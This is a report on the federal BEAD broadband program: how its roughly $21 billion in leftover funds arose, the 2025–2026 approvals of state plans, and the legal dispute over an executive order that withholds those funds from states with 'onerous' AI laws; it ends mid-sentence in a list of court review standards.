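# NTIA's BEAD approvals and the broadband funds tied to state AI laws

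## The BEAD program, its approvals and the money left over

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program provides federal grants for high-speed internet service. Congress created it in November 2021, in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, with $42.45 billion for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program under Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth. By late August 2026, NTIA had approved a spending plan for every state and territory. The plans left about half of the money uncommitted, roughly $21 billion by NTIA's estimate.

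The leftover money became part of a dispute over AI regulation on December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directs the Commerce Department to deny leftover BEAD funds to states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous". But NTIA had already frozen the money for every state six months earlier, as part of an overhaul to cut the cost of building networks.

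### What Congress set up

The size of a state's allocation depends on how many of its homes and businesses lack service. Under the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, section 1702 of title 47, a location is unserved if it cannot get reliable broadband at 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. A location that clears that bar but cannot get 100 and 20 is underserved. Congress gave each state a minimum of $100 million (four small territories split another $100 million), set aside a tenth of the program for areas that are expensive to reach, and divided the rest by unserved locations. For a state, the sum works out as:

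Allocation = $100 million + $4.245 billion × (the state's share of the country's unserved locations in high-cost areas) + about $33 billion × (the state's share of all unserved locations)

Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* dates the BEAD allocations to June 2023. They do not depend on what the networks actually cost to build, so a state that later found a cheaper way to build kept the same allocation and had money left over.

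A state needs two approvals to receive its full allocation. It first files a letter of intent and then an Initial Proposal, which explains how it will run a competition among internet providers. Approval of the Initial Proposal releases at least 20 percent of the allocation. Local governments, nonprofits and providers can then challenge the state's list of eligible locations. The state picks its winning bids and files a Final Proposal, and approval of that proposal releases the rest. For both proposals, the Assistant Secretary must decide whether the proposed use of funds complies with the list of permitted uses, is in the public interest, and "effectuates the purposes of this Act". If a proposal fails, NTIA must notify the state and let it resubmit.

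The permitted uses are in subsection (f). States may award grants for:

1. networks that reach unserved and underserved locations;
2. connections for community anchor institutions, such as schools, libraries and clinics, that lack gigabit service;
3. data collection, broadband mapping and planning;
4. internet and Wi-Fi equipment, or reduced-cost service, in apartment buildings;
5. broadband adoption, including programs that supply affordable devices;
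6. any other use the Assistant Secretary finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program".

When they fund network construction, states must prioritize unserved locations, then underserved locations, then anchor institutions. Spending on things other than networks, such as training, devices and mapping, is called non-deployment.

If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, Congress requires the Assistant Secretary to reallocate the unused amount to other states with approved Final Proposals, again in proportion to unserved locations. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) emphasizes that NTIA reviews spending plans, but a formula governs both the original shares and any later transfer between states. McGrail is senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and argues against the AI condition, but the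 description of the formula closely follows the statutory text.

### The June 2025 restructuring

By the spring of 2025, NTIA had approved Final Proposals from Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada under the Biden administration's rules, and the three states were preparing to build. Other states were partway through choosing providers. Michigan had already run a full selection round with 392 applications. In June, NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* required all of them to hold at least one more competition, which the agency called the "Benefit of the Bargain" round.

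NTIA began by removing requirements that the Biden administration's 2022 funding notice had added to those in the statute, including rules on labor practices, climate resilience, net neutrality and open access to funded networks. Providers still had to offer a low-cost plan, because Congress required one, but NTIA barred states from setting its price.

Congress told states to favor "priority broadband projects", which the 2022 notice had limited to end-to-end fiber. NTIA also replaced that limit with a performance test: speeds of at least 100 megabits per second down and 20 up, a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds, and a network that can easily scale to higher speeds. Cable, fixed wireless (which reaches a building by radio) and low-Earth-orbit satellite service could now qualify.

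Under the new scoring rules, states had to choose the combination of bids with the lowest total cost to the program. A state could weigh other factors only when a competing bid came within 15 percent of the lowest cost per location. Those factors were how soon the provider would build, how good the network would be, and whether the provider had already won a provisional award. NTIA also reserved the right to reject any project it found too expensive, and gave as an example Nevada's earlier plan, which had 24 project areas costing $100,000 or more per location.

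For the new round, NTIA rescinded every earlier Final Proposal approval, saying the old plans no longer served the program's goals or the agency's priorities. States also had to cancel their provisional awards. They had 90 days to rerun the bidding and submit new plans, and NTIA promised to finish reviewing each plan within 90 days of receiving it.

The paragraph on non-deployment funding matters most for the later AI dispute. In it, NTIA rescinded its approval of all the non-deployment activities in the states' Initial Proposals, refused to reimburse new spending on them, and said it would issue updated guidance "in the future". It also told states that their new Final Proposals needed to detail only deployment projects.

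This hold covered all 56 states and territories, whatever their laws. States with no AI legislation lost their approval for digital-skills classes on the same day as California. The executive order, issued six months later, added a condition to money that states already could not spend. Because the new Final Proposals dealt only with construction, NTIA could approve all of them without deciding how states could use the rest of their allocations.

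### How about $21 billion came to be left over

States moved quickly at first. NTIA announced in *All 56 States and Territories Receive Approval* that it had approved every corrected Initial Proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves Updated BEAD Initial Proposals From All 56 States and Territories* (2025) dates this to July 21. By then, 48 of the 56 had opened their new rounds. Final Proposals were due on September 4, 2025.

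The bids came in far below the allocations. Broadband Breakfast, a trade news outlet, added up the plans after NTIA had approved the last of them. Its article *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (2026) reports that the plans commit $18.19 billion to reach 3.79 million locations. Fiber will serve 62.9 percent of those locations, satellite 21.9 percent, fixed wireless 13.3 percent and cable 1.9 percent. After setting aside the 2 percent that states may keep for administration, the outlet put the leftover at about $22.5 billion. NTIA's figure of $21 billion is older, as the agency was already using it in November 2025, before three states and territories had filed.

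In California's plan, funding per location depends heavily on the technology. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) runs BEAD in the state. In the draft *Resolution T-17920* (2026), its staff list $1.338 billion for wired and ground-based wireless networks to 196,385 locations, or about $6,800 each, and $76.6 million for satellite service to 72,937 locations, or about $1,050 each. In Hawaii, Clark reports, a buildout once expected to cost $95 million will reach the same locations for $31 million in federal funds.

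NTIA calls the entire $21 billion outside the construction plans "savings", but only part of it comes from cheaper bids. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026), an overview of California's plan, subtracts the plan's $1.415 billion deployment cost from the state's $1.864 billion allocation and labels the $449 million difference "Cost Savings". Under the Biden administration, however, states had already earmarked part of their allocations for broadband adoption and workforce training rather than construction. Some construction was also dropped for lack of eligible locations. Officials found none in Puerto Rico or the District of Columbia, so the approved plans there contain no deployment projects.

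The leftover money is spread very unevenly across the states. The figures below come from Clark, except California's, which come from NTIA. The last column is a rounded difference, before deducting administrative costs.

| State | Approved for deployment | Share of allocation | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $587 million | 85% | about $100 million |
| Illinois | $831 million | 80% | about $210 million |
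| California | $1.415 billion | 76% | $449 million |
| Idaho | $426 million | 73% | about $160 million |
| Wisconsin | $696 million | 65% | about $375 million |
| Michigan | $917 million | 59% | about $640 million |

Reports on Illinois differ. Fierce Network's *NTIA signs off on Illinois BEAD final proposal* (2026) gives about $169 million, which fits an allocation of $1 billion better than the $1.04 billion Clark uses. At the other end of the range, Florida's plan commits 20 percent of its allocation and Nebraska's only 11 percent. Any condition on the leftover money therefore puts at stake nearly nine-tenths of Nebraska's allocation and about a quarter of California's.

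The totals are also still changing. By the end of June 2026, some providers had refused to sign their contracts, affecting at least 54,000 locations and forcing states to find replacements. In July NTIA asked states to cut satellite awards because new federal maps showed that some locations already had service or were not homes or businesses that needed it. The Advanced Communications Law and Policy Institute estimated that this could remove 35 percent of the program's satellite locations. Even a cut that size would add only modestly to the leftover money, because satellite service costs so little per location.

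### Remaining funds and non-deployment funds

The $21 billion is "remaining funds", the part of the allocations that the Final Proposals did not commit. Press reports often call all of it "non-deployment funds", but that term means BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. Before the restructuring, states had planned to spend what was left after construction on non-deployment activities, which may explain the usage.

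NTIA announced a supplemental deployment round on September 3, 2026. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that some of the $21 billion will go to homes and businesses that still lack service but were not eligible for the 2025 bidding. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) noted that the agency did not say how much money the round will receive and left other uses to later guidance. Because part of the remaining funds will pay for deployment, the difference between "remaining funding" and "non-deployment funds" now has a practical effect. It also matters for the AI condition, because the executive order uses both terms.

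### The approvals, November 2025 to August 2026

NTIA approved the first 18 restructured plans on November 18, 2025. They came from Arkansas, Connecticut, Delaware, Georgia, Hawaii, Iowa, Louisiana, Maine, Montana, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Virginia and Wyoming, along with Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. NTIA (2025) put the savings from these plans at about $6 billion and expected at least $21 billion nationwide. Louisiana had already signed its award, worth about $498.2 million according to Wireless Estimator's *BEAD goes big*. NTIA approved a nineteenth plan, from Texas, on November 20 and put its savings at $2 billion (NTIA, 2025).

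Approvals then came faster. NTIA's *BroadbandUSA Monthly Newsletter* (2025) reported 32 by December 5, less than a week before the president signed the AI order. Randall, in *BEAD approvals moving forward at a steady clip*, counted 42 in mid-January 2026, by which time NTIA had received all 56 plans. NTIA's *BroadbandUSA Monthly Newsletter* (2026) reported that the total reached 50 on February 9 and 52 later that month. NTIA later announced 54, leaving only California and Illinois without approval.

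NTIA said little during the approvals about what would happen to the unspent money. At the time of the first approvals, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Commerce Department* reported that this was unclear, though Roth had suggested spending some of the money on faster permitting. In February, NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) put the savings at about half of all BEAD funding and invited suggestions for their use at a listening session that week. The announcement did not mention the AI order, which had been issued two months earlier.

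After NTIA approves its plan, a state also needs clearance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before it can access its money, according to Fierce Network's *BEAD approval tracker*. NIST, another Commerce Department agency, acts as the program's grants manager. It sends plans back for changes much less often than NTIA does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois BEAD Plan Approved* (2026), but the extra step still takes time. On March 18, 2026, when NTIA had approved more than 50 plans, Telecompetitor counted 39 states with NIST clearance and 32 with signed awards.

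### The wait in California and Illinois

The two missing approvals came up at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on June 30, 2026. Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, said she found it "a little hard to believe" that the two states still waiting happened to be among the bluest in the country. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that she asked Roth whether anyone had directed her to slow California's application, or whether NTIA was holding the state to a different standard. Roth denied both and said the administration was "working actively" to get the plan approved. She told Representative Robin Kelly of Illinois that her state's approval was delayed because its proposal "didn't meet the mark, in terms of finding efficiencies".

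NTIA approved California's plan on July 17, 2026, and Illinois's on August 25. Both states had waited far longer than the 90 days NTIA had promised. California waited 210 days after submitting its plan on December 19, 2025. Illinois officials said they had first applied in September 2025 and "waited almost one year".

Part of California's delay came before the review. The state had won repeated extensions of the September deadline because of its many eligible locations and its own legal requirements, but the most recent extension came at NTIA's request. Broadband Breakfast's *California Announces Grant Winners With BEAD Final Proposal* reports that NTIA told the state in November 2025 to delay publishing its plan for public comment, and that neither side said why.

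California's plan went through eight rounds of revisions during NTIA's review, according to CPUC staff. NTIA asked the state to justify expensive projects, rejected four requests to waive providers' matching contributions, and pressed for lower costs. The state renegotiated with some winning providers and dropped locations that NTIA considered ineligible. The final plan was about $161 million cheaper and covered some 69,000 fewer locations, nearly all of them satellite. Illinois's plan also shrank, from $970 million in the draft to $831 million, with fewer fiber and satellite locations and more than twice as much fixed wireless.

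This looks more like a negotiation over money than neglect, though the staff list no new request from NTIA between March 27 and May 28. The first batch of approvals included Connecticut, Hawaii and Rhode Island, which is evidence against a general policy of holding back Democratic states. Yet cost does not fully explain the wait either. Oregon, another Democratic state, had its approval by early February for a plan that uses 85 percent of its allocation, a larger share than California's or Illinois's. The comparison does not refute Roth, because Oregon's plan is much smaller in dollars and a state's overall share is weak evidence of whether particular projects cost too much. But it does show that a high share of spending was not enough by itself to hold up a plan for most of a year.

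In early September both states were still waiting for NIST. California has since accepted its award but disputes the terms. The state still wants to enforce its net neutrality law and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their territory who asks (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

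## The order that ties the leftover money to state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to make BEAD grants conditional on states not regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Five months later, President Trump pursued much the same aim without new legislation in Executive Order 14365, which places a condition on BEAD money that Congress had already divided among the states.

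### The 2025 attempt in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but confines it to spending and revenue. A plain ban was unlikely to meet that test, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money.

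TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces Cruz's first text, from June 5. That text would have added $500 million to BEAD and made AI infrastructure a permitted use. It would also have barred NTIA, for ten years, from committing BEAD funds to a state that enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term was broad enough to include a credit score or any other computed rating that materially influences a human decision. The text exempted laws meant to ease AI deployment.

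Cruz released a revised version on June 25 that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". His committee's summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, said that a state would have to comply "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the new $500 million. A state that declined could continue regulating AI and keep its original BEAD allocation.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the condition could reach all $42.45 billion. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she pointed out that the restriction covered money made available under "this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute. NTIA had already committed the original money to the states, but the states had not yet committed any of it to internet providers, and the revised text blocked those commitments too. NTIA could also take money back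 from a state that did not comply and reissue it with the AI condition attached. Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. By her reading, all of Utah's $317 million could be frozen even if the state wanted none of the new money.

The June 25 wording gave Cantwell good grounds for her reading. The Center for American Progress (2025), in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions*, read the text the same way, but an update to the article noted that a June 27 rewrite had fixed nearly all the problems. Cantwell then made a different argument. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), her office said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to accept the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. Cruz's office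 replied that she was "still wrong".

By June 30 Cruz had agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium. The moratorium would last five years, and states could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support that night and forced a vote on removing the whole provision. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025), only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

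The 99-1 margin probably overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and maintained that the compromise would have passed "easily". Still, the opposition crossed party lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

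### How the order works

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot override state law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, stresses this in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). Colorado's and California's AI laws stayed on the books after Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. *Executive Order 14365* (2025) instead puts pressure on the states through lawsuits and grants. For BEAD, the process has three steps:

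1. The Commerce Department publishes an evaluation of existing state AI laws and identifies the "onerous" ones (section 4).
2. NTIA issues a notice, referred to here as the AI Policy Notice, that sets the conditions for receiving remaining BEAD funds (section 5(a)).
3. Under that notice, a state with a listed law cannot receive non-deployment funds, as far as federal law permits NTIA to exclude it.

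The order does not define "onerous". Commerce is to look for laws that conflict with the policy in section 2, which is to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". It must at least identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce can also list other laws that it considers too burdensome.

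Commerce makes the choice in consultation with four White House officials, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post that David Sacks held when Trump signed the order. No court has to find a law unconstitutional first. The order contains no procedure for a state to contest its listing or be removed after changing its law.

Section 3 creates an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department to sue states, and Commerce must separately identify laws to refer to it. A referral alone does not take away a state's BEAD money, because section 5(a) applies only to states with laws that Commerce labels "onerous."

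The order also requires NTIA's notice to describe how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD-funded networks, the growth of AI applications that depend on them, and the program's goal of universal service. This is how the administration links AI regulation to broadband, and much of the legal dispute is about whether that link is strong enough.

The list and the notice were both due by March 11, 2026, 90 days after the order, even though the notice depends on the list. NTIA could write a general rule that refers to whatever list Commerce publishes, but it cannot tell any particular state that it is ineligible until the list exists.

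### Which funds a listed state would lose

Section 5(a) uses two terms for the money. NTIA must set conditions for "remaining funding", but states with onerous laws lose "non-deployment funds". The difference hardly mattered in December 2025, but it matters now because the supplemental deployment round will pay for construction.

If the two terms mean the same thing, a listed state loses its entire remainder. If "non-deployment funds" has its usual BEAD meaning, the state could still receive money for new networks and would lose only the rest. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimates, according to Neenan, that the new round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. On the narrower reading, the AI condition would then apply to roughly $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion. That amount could be higher, because Santorelli assumed up to 1 million additional locations and an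 NTIA slide deck put the number closer to 477,000.

The order describes the remaining funding as money "saved through" the Benefit of the Bargain reforms. A state could argue that this wording excludes money it had set aside for broadband adoption or training before the reforms began. NTIA routinely calls the whole remainder "savings," which suggests it would disagree.

### Why an agreement not to enforce may not be enough

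Section 5(b) directs agencies across the federal government to determine whether they may attach AI conditions to their discretionary grants. A state could qualify by not enacting a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant.

Section 5(a) offers no such agreement for BEAD. Cruz's failed provision was also more flexible because it restricted enforcement of state AI laws without repealing them.

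| Measure | Money at stake | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz provision (June 25, 2025 text) | $500 million in new funds; all BEAD funds in Cantwell's reading | Stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years |
| Order, section 5(a) | Leftover BEAD funds | Have no law on the Commerce list |
| Order, section 5(b) | Other discretionary grants, where an agency decides it may add the condition | Have no conflicting law, or agree not to enforce it during the grant |

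The difference could matter because an agreement not to enforce a law is temporary and a state's executive branch may be able to sign one by itself, while repeal requires the legislature. NTIA might try to add a non-enforcement option, since section 5(a) leaves it to specify the "conditions" for receiving funds. But under the next sentence, the notice "must" make states with listed laws ineligible, which leaves little room for such an option.

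Section 5(b) is weaker in other ways. It has no deadline, and agencies need only determine whether they can impose a condition, while Section 5(a) requires NTIA to impose one.

### What changed from the leaked draft

A draft of the order, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", leaked on November 19, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) quotes the draft's BEAD provision, which is almost identical to the one in the final order. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to the moratorium Congress debated that summer.

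Most of the changes were to the order's statement of purpose. The draft criticized two state laws by name: Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to write and publish safety protocols. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft as calling SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The final order keeps the criticism of Colorado but does not mention SB 53. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target the California law.

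The White House also added exceptions for child safety laws, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions are in section 8, which concerns a proposal for federal legislation, and do not limit the Commerce list or the BEAD condition. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but nothing in section 4 binds Commerce to that statement. Bullock adds that "child safety" is a loose category, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

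### The missing list

Commerce has not announced a list of onerous laws. Axios (2026) reported on April 24 that the department had neither completed nor publicly announced the evaluation or the broadband conditions, six weeks after both were due. Commerce did not respond to Axios's request for comment. In mid-June the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money from one. No later announcement has come to light, and any account of which laws are "onerous" is a prediction until Commerce announces its list.

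Section 6 of the order gives the Federal Communications Commission 90 days from the list's publication to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. That period has not started because the list has not yet been published.

A late list could also be longer, because Section 4 covers "existing" state AI laws, which would presumably include any that states enact before Commerce publishes it. In June 2026, for example, the governor of Illinois had not yet signed a bill on advanced AI models that had passed the legislature almost unanimously. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois with California and New York as the states that had enacted such laws.

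### Which states are exposed

All states are waiting for permission to spend their remaining funds, whether or not they regulate AI. Keith (2026) reported at the end of September in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that NTIA had still not told states how they could use money for purposes other than construction. Few states can be certain that the AI condition will not affect them. At the signing, Sacks said that state legislatures had produced more than 1,000 AI bills and passed over 100, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). Fierce Network reported that Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, told investors that both red and blue states would press the government to define "onerous".

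The threat may have the most effect in states that are not obvious targets. Bullock cites an argument from the 2025 debate that small, rural, conservative states need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to give it up and keep their laws. The sums partly support this argument, since Nebraska and Florida have a far larger share of their allocations at stake than California. Republican leaders in such states may also be reluctant to confront the administration, though Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed a later attempt in Congress to override state AI laws.

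**Colorado** is the only state whose law the order criticizes by name. The law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The order argues that the law might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, which would put it in the first of Commerce's two mandatory categories. Bullock considers it a bad law but rejects that description, pointing out that it prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and that none of its requirements appeared to dictate untruthful output.

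Colorado has since repealed the regulations. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that they were nevertheless at the center of a new federal proposal. Section 5(a) applies to states "with" onerous AI laws, so on a plain reading Colorado should not lose money over a law it no longer has. Its risk of losing money now depends on whether Commerce objects to anything else the state has enacted.

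Observers expect Commerce to list laws from California, New York and Illinois, but they are less sure which ones. Bullock thought the administration would likely target both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers of advanced models to have safety protocols. In March 2026 S&P Global named the RAISE Act, Illinois's biometric privacy act and Colorado's law as likely targets. The new Illinois law goes further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it unclear whether Commerce would include newer laws on AI companions, such as California's SB 243.

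The laws on advanced models seem closest to the second mandatory category, compelled disclosure. To place them there, Commerce would have to conclude that the disclosures may be unconstitutional. It could avoid that question by calling the laws burdensome and listing them under its general power.

California has $449 million at stake and Illinois roughly $170 million to $210 million. Both could lose less if the condition doesn't cover money for the supplemental round.

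California has also enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The state could therefore have to repeal several laws to avoid the condition, depending on how many Commerce lists.

The AI condition does not apply to California's construction award. Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse that money, as Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, because they were concerned that the grant terms would override state regulations on other subjects. State legislators have already dropped a plan for one such regulation, a cap on broadband prices for low-income households, after learning that they would have to exempt providers taking part in BEAD.

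## Whether NTIA may lawfully attach the condition

The BEAD statute does not mention artificial intelligence. To deny a state its leftover money over an AI law, NTIA would have to base its authority on general wording about the public interest and the program's goals. The administration had not yet fully argued its case in court when McGrail analyzed the question in January 2026, but the order cites the provisions it would rely on.

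### The administration's case

The order cites subsections (e) and (f) of section 1702, which contain the approval tests and the list of permitted uses. Two of the tests are broad. They require spending to be in the public interest and to serve the Act's purposes, and Congress did not define "public interest". Subsection (c) makes each state's allocation "subject to approval", so the administration can argue that the formula sets only the maximum a state may receive. Subsection (f) also permits any use the Assistant Secretary considers necessary for the program's goals.

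As McGrail reconstructs the argument linking state AI laws to BEAD, AI applications need fast connections, so laws that burden AI could reduce demand for the networks BEAD pays for. A rural provider with too few customers might then struggle to keep its network running. The U.S. Code gives this argument some support. Congress told states to favor networks that can meet "the evolving connectivity needs of households and businesses" and support "other advanced services", which suggests that it cared about how people would use their connections.

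NTIA has also used its approval power broadly before, adding labor and climate rules under Biden and removing them in June 2025. The June notice required each state to comply "to gain approval of its Final Proposal", according to a text in the Congressional Record (2025). The administration could also argue that the AI condition is consistent with the formula, because money denied to one state would go to others under the same formula.

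Supporters of the order have mostly defended its policy rather than the legality of the BEAD condition. Broadband Breakfast reported, for example, that the tech industry welcomed the attempt to override state AI laws. The most detailed official argument for tying BEAD money to state law concerns broadband regulation, in a grant term known as Condition 50.

### What the approval tests cover

McGrail, who advised the deputy commerce secretary under Biden, argues that the approval tests apply to a state's spending plan, not its other policies. The wording supports him, because the Assistant Secretary must determine whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest. Buying laptops for a library is the same use of funds whether or not the state regulates chatbots. The Biden-era rules are a poor precedent for the administration's condition because they mainly governed how states and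 providers carried out BEAD projects.

The catch-all supports the administration's position even less. McGrail reads it narrowly because most of the uses listed before it concern the mechanics of connecting people. That reason may not be enough on its own, since the list also includes broadband adoption. But subsection (f) lists what states may spend the money on. The catch-all lets the Assistant Secretary add to that list, and nothing in it lets her refuse money to a state because of its laws.

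McGrail also argues that the condition would undermine the funding formula. NTIA can reject a plan that costs too much or fails to serve the right locations, but if it could deny a state's share over an unrelated policy, the rules for allocating and reallocating the money would mean little. The reallocation clause applies when a state misses a deadline, fails to win approval or does not use its full allocation. The administration can reply that the clause shows Congress expected some states to lose money, but a state that NTIA has forbidden to spend its money has not failed to use it in the ordinary sense.

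The states' position has improved since McGrail wrote. Under the statute, once the Assistant Secretary approves a state's Final Proposal, she "shall make available" the remainder of its allocation, and NTIA has now approved all 56 Final Proposals. A state could argue that NTIA already owes it the leftover money. NTIA would presumably answer that it approved only construction plans and that states must still propose uses for the rest. But the statute allows each state just one Final Proposal, so NTIA might have to treat any later request as a correction to the one it already approved. The state's argument would challenge NTIA's hold on every state's leftover money, as well as the AI condition.

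The theory about demand also has problems. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply to developers whose products people use all over the country, so any drop in broadband demand they caused would presumably occur in Nebraska as well as in California, and withholding California's money would not help networks in either state. McGrail also questions the theory's limits. NTIA could use the same reasoning to withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, since blockchain applications need internet connections too.

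### Whether Congress had to speak clearly

Even if a court found the statute ambiguous, McGrail argues, three rules of interpretation should decide the case for the states.

Under the **major questions doctrine**, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power over matters of "vast economic and political significance". McGrail relies partly on the $21 billion at stake, but that figure overstates the direct effect because only states with listed laws would lose money. The stronger point is that NTIA would be using a broadband program to shape national AI policy. Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to regulations, but in 2023 the Supreme Court also applied it to the cancellation of student loans. The administration therefore could not easily avoid the doctrine by calling BEAD a grant program.

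Senator Cruz's failed 2025 provision also helps the states. It would have amended the BEAD statute to add an AI condition, which suggests that even supporters of such a condition saw a need for new legislation. However, courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from failed bills, and Cruz may have wanted to make the condition mandatory rather than leave it to NTIA.

A second rule requires Congress to state **conditions on federal grants** "unambiguously", so that states know what they are agreeing to. The administration could say that NTIA will publish its AI Policy Notice before any state accepts leftover money. McGrail answers that the condition must appear in the statute or in rules the statute clearly authorizes. The rule seems to be the most direct objection to the AI condition, because it was designed for grant disputes. It also fits BEAD's history, since states joined the program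 and planned their spending years before the order.

The last rule requires "unmistakably clear" language before federal law displaces **traditional state authority**, such as consumer protection. It fits less well here because a state can keep its AI law by giving up the money, so the condition pressures state authority without displacing it.

### The constitutional limits on grant conditions

The Constitution limits even those conditions that Congress states clearly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The case gave courts five tests. A condition must:

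- serve the general welfare;
- give states clear notice;
- relate to the federal interest in the program;
- not violate another part of the Constitution;
- not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion".

McGrail expects the clear notice and relatedness tests to depend largely on how a court reads the BEAD statute. A judge who accepts that AI laws threaten BEAD networks will probably also find the condition related to the program, while one who rejects that claim can rule for the states without deciding the constitutional question. He thinks the administration would probably pass the other three tests, including coercion.

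The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026), by contrast, named coercion as a likely ground for a challenge. The arithmetic favors McGrail. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of their existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. That money made up more than 10 percent of a state's overall budget. McGrail puts the BEAD figure for the most exposed states at roughly 2 to 3 percent of annual spending. In West Virginia, it is about 2.8 percent of a $20.4 billion budget:

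0.028 × $20.4 billion ≈ $570 million

West Virginia's pool would have to exceed $2 billion to reach the level in *NFIB*. The comparison is also between a one-time grant and a single year's budget. Spread over four years, $570 million would be about 0.7 percent of annual spending, or less if the AI condition does not cover money for the supplemental deployment round.

The numbers leave some room for a coercion claim. The Court set no exact threshold in *NFIB*. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget, so West Virginia falls somewhere between the two cases. The states could also argue that the administration is threatening money Congress had already divided among them, much as the Medicaid law threatened existing funding. But a court would have to extend *NFIB* a long way to accept the claim.

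A simpler constitutional argument is that the president wrote this condition, whereas Congress wrote the ones in *Dole* and *NFIB*. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set the terms of federal spending, and an agency can add conditions only if Congress has authorized it to. The dispute therefore depends again on the meaning of the BEAD statute.

### Why a suit would be hard to bring

The states seem to have the better argument on the statute, but they may struggle to get a court to rule on it. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to seek public comment on new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted the Assistant Secretary's BEAD decisions from both requirements. It also gave the federal district court in Washington, D.C., exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to those decisions, and told the court to uphold a decision unless:

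- someone obtained it by "corruption, fraud, or undue means";
- the Assistant Secretary was actually partial or corrupt;
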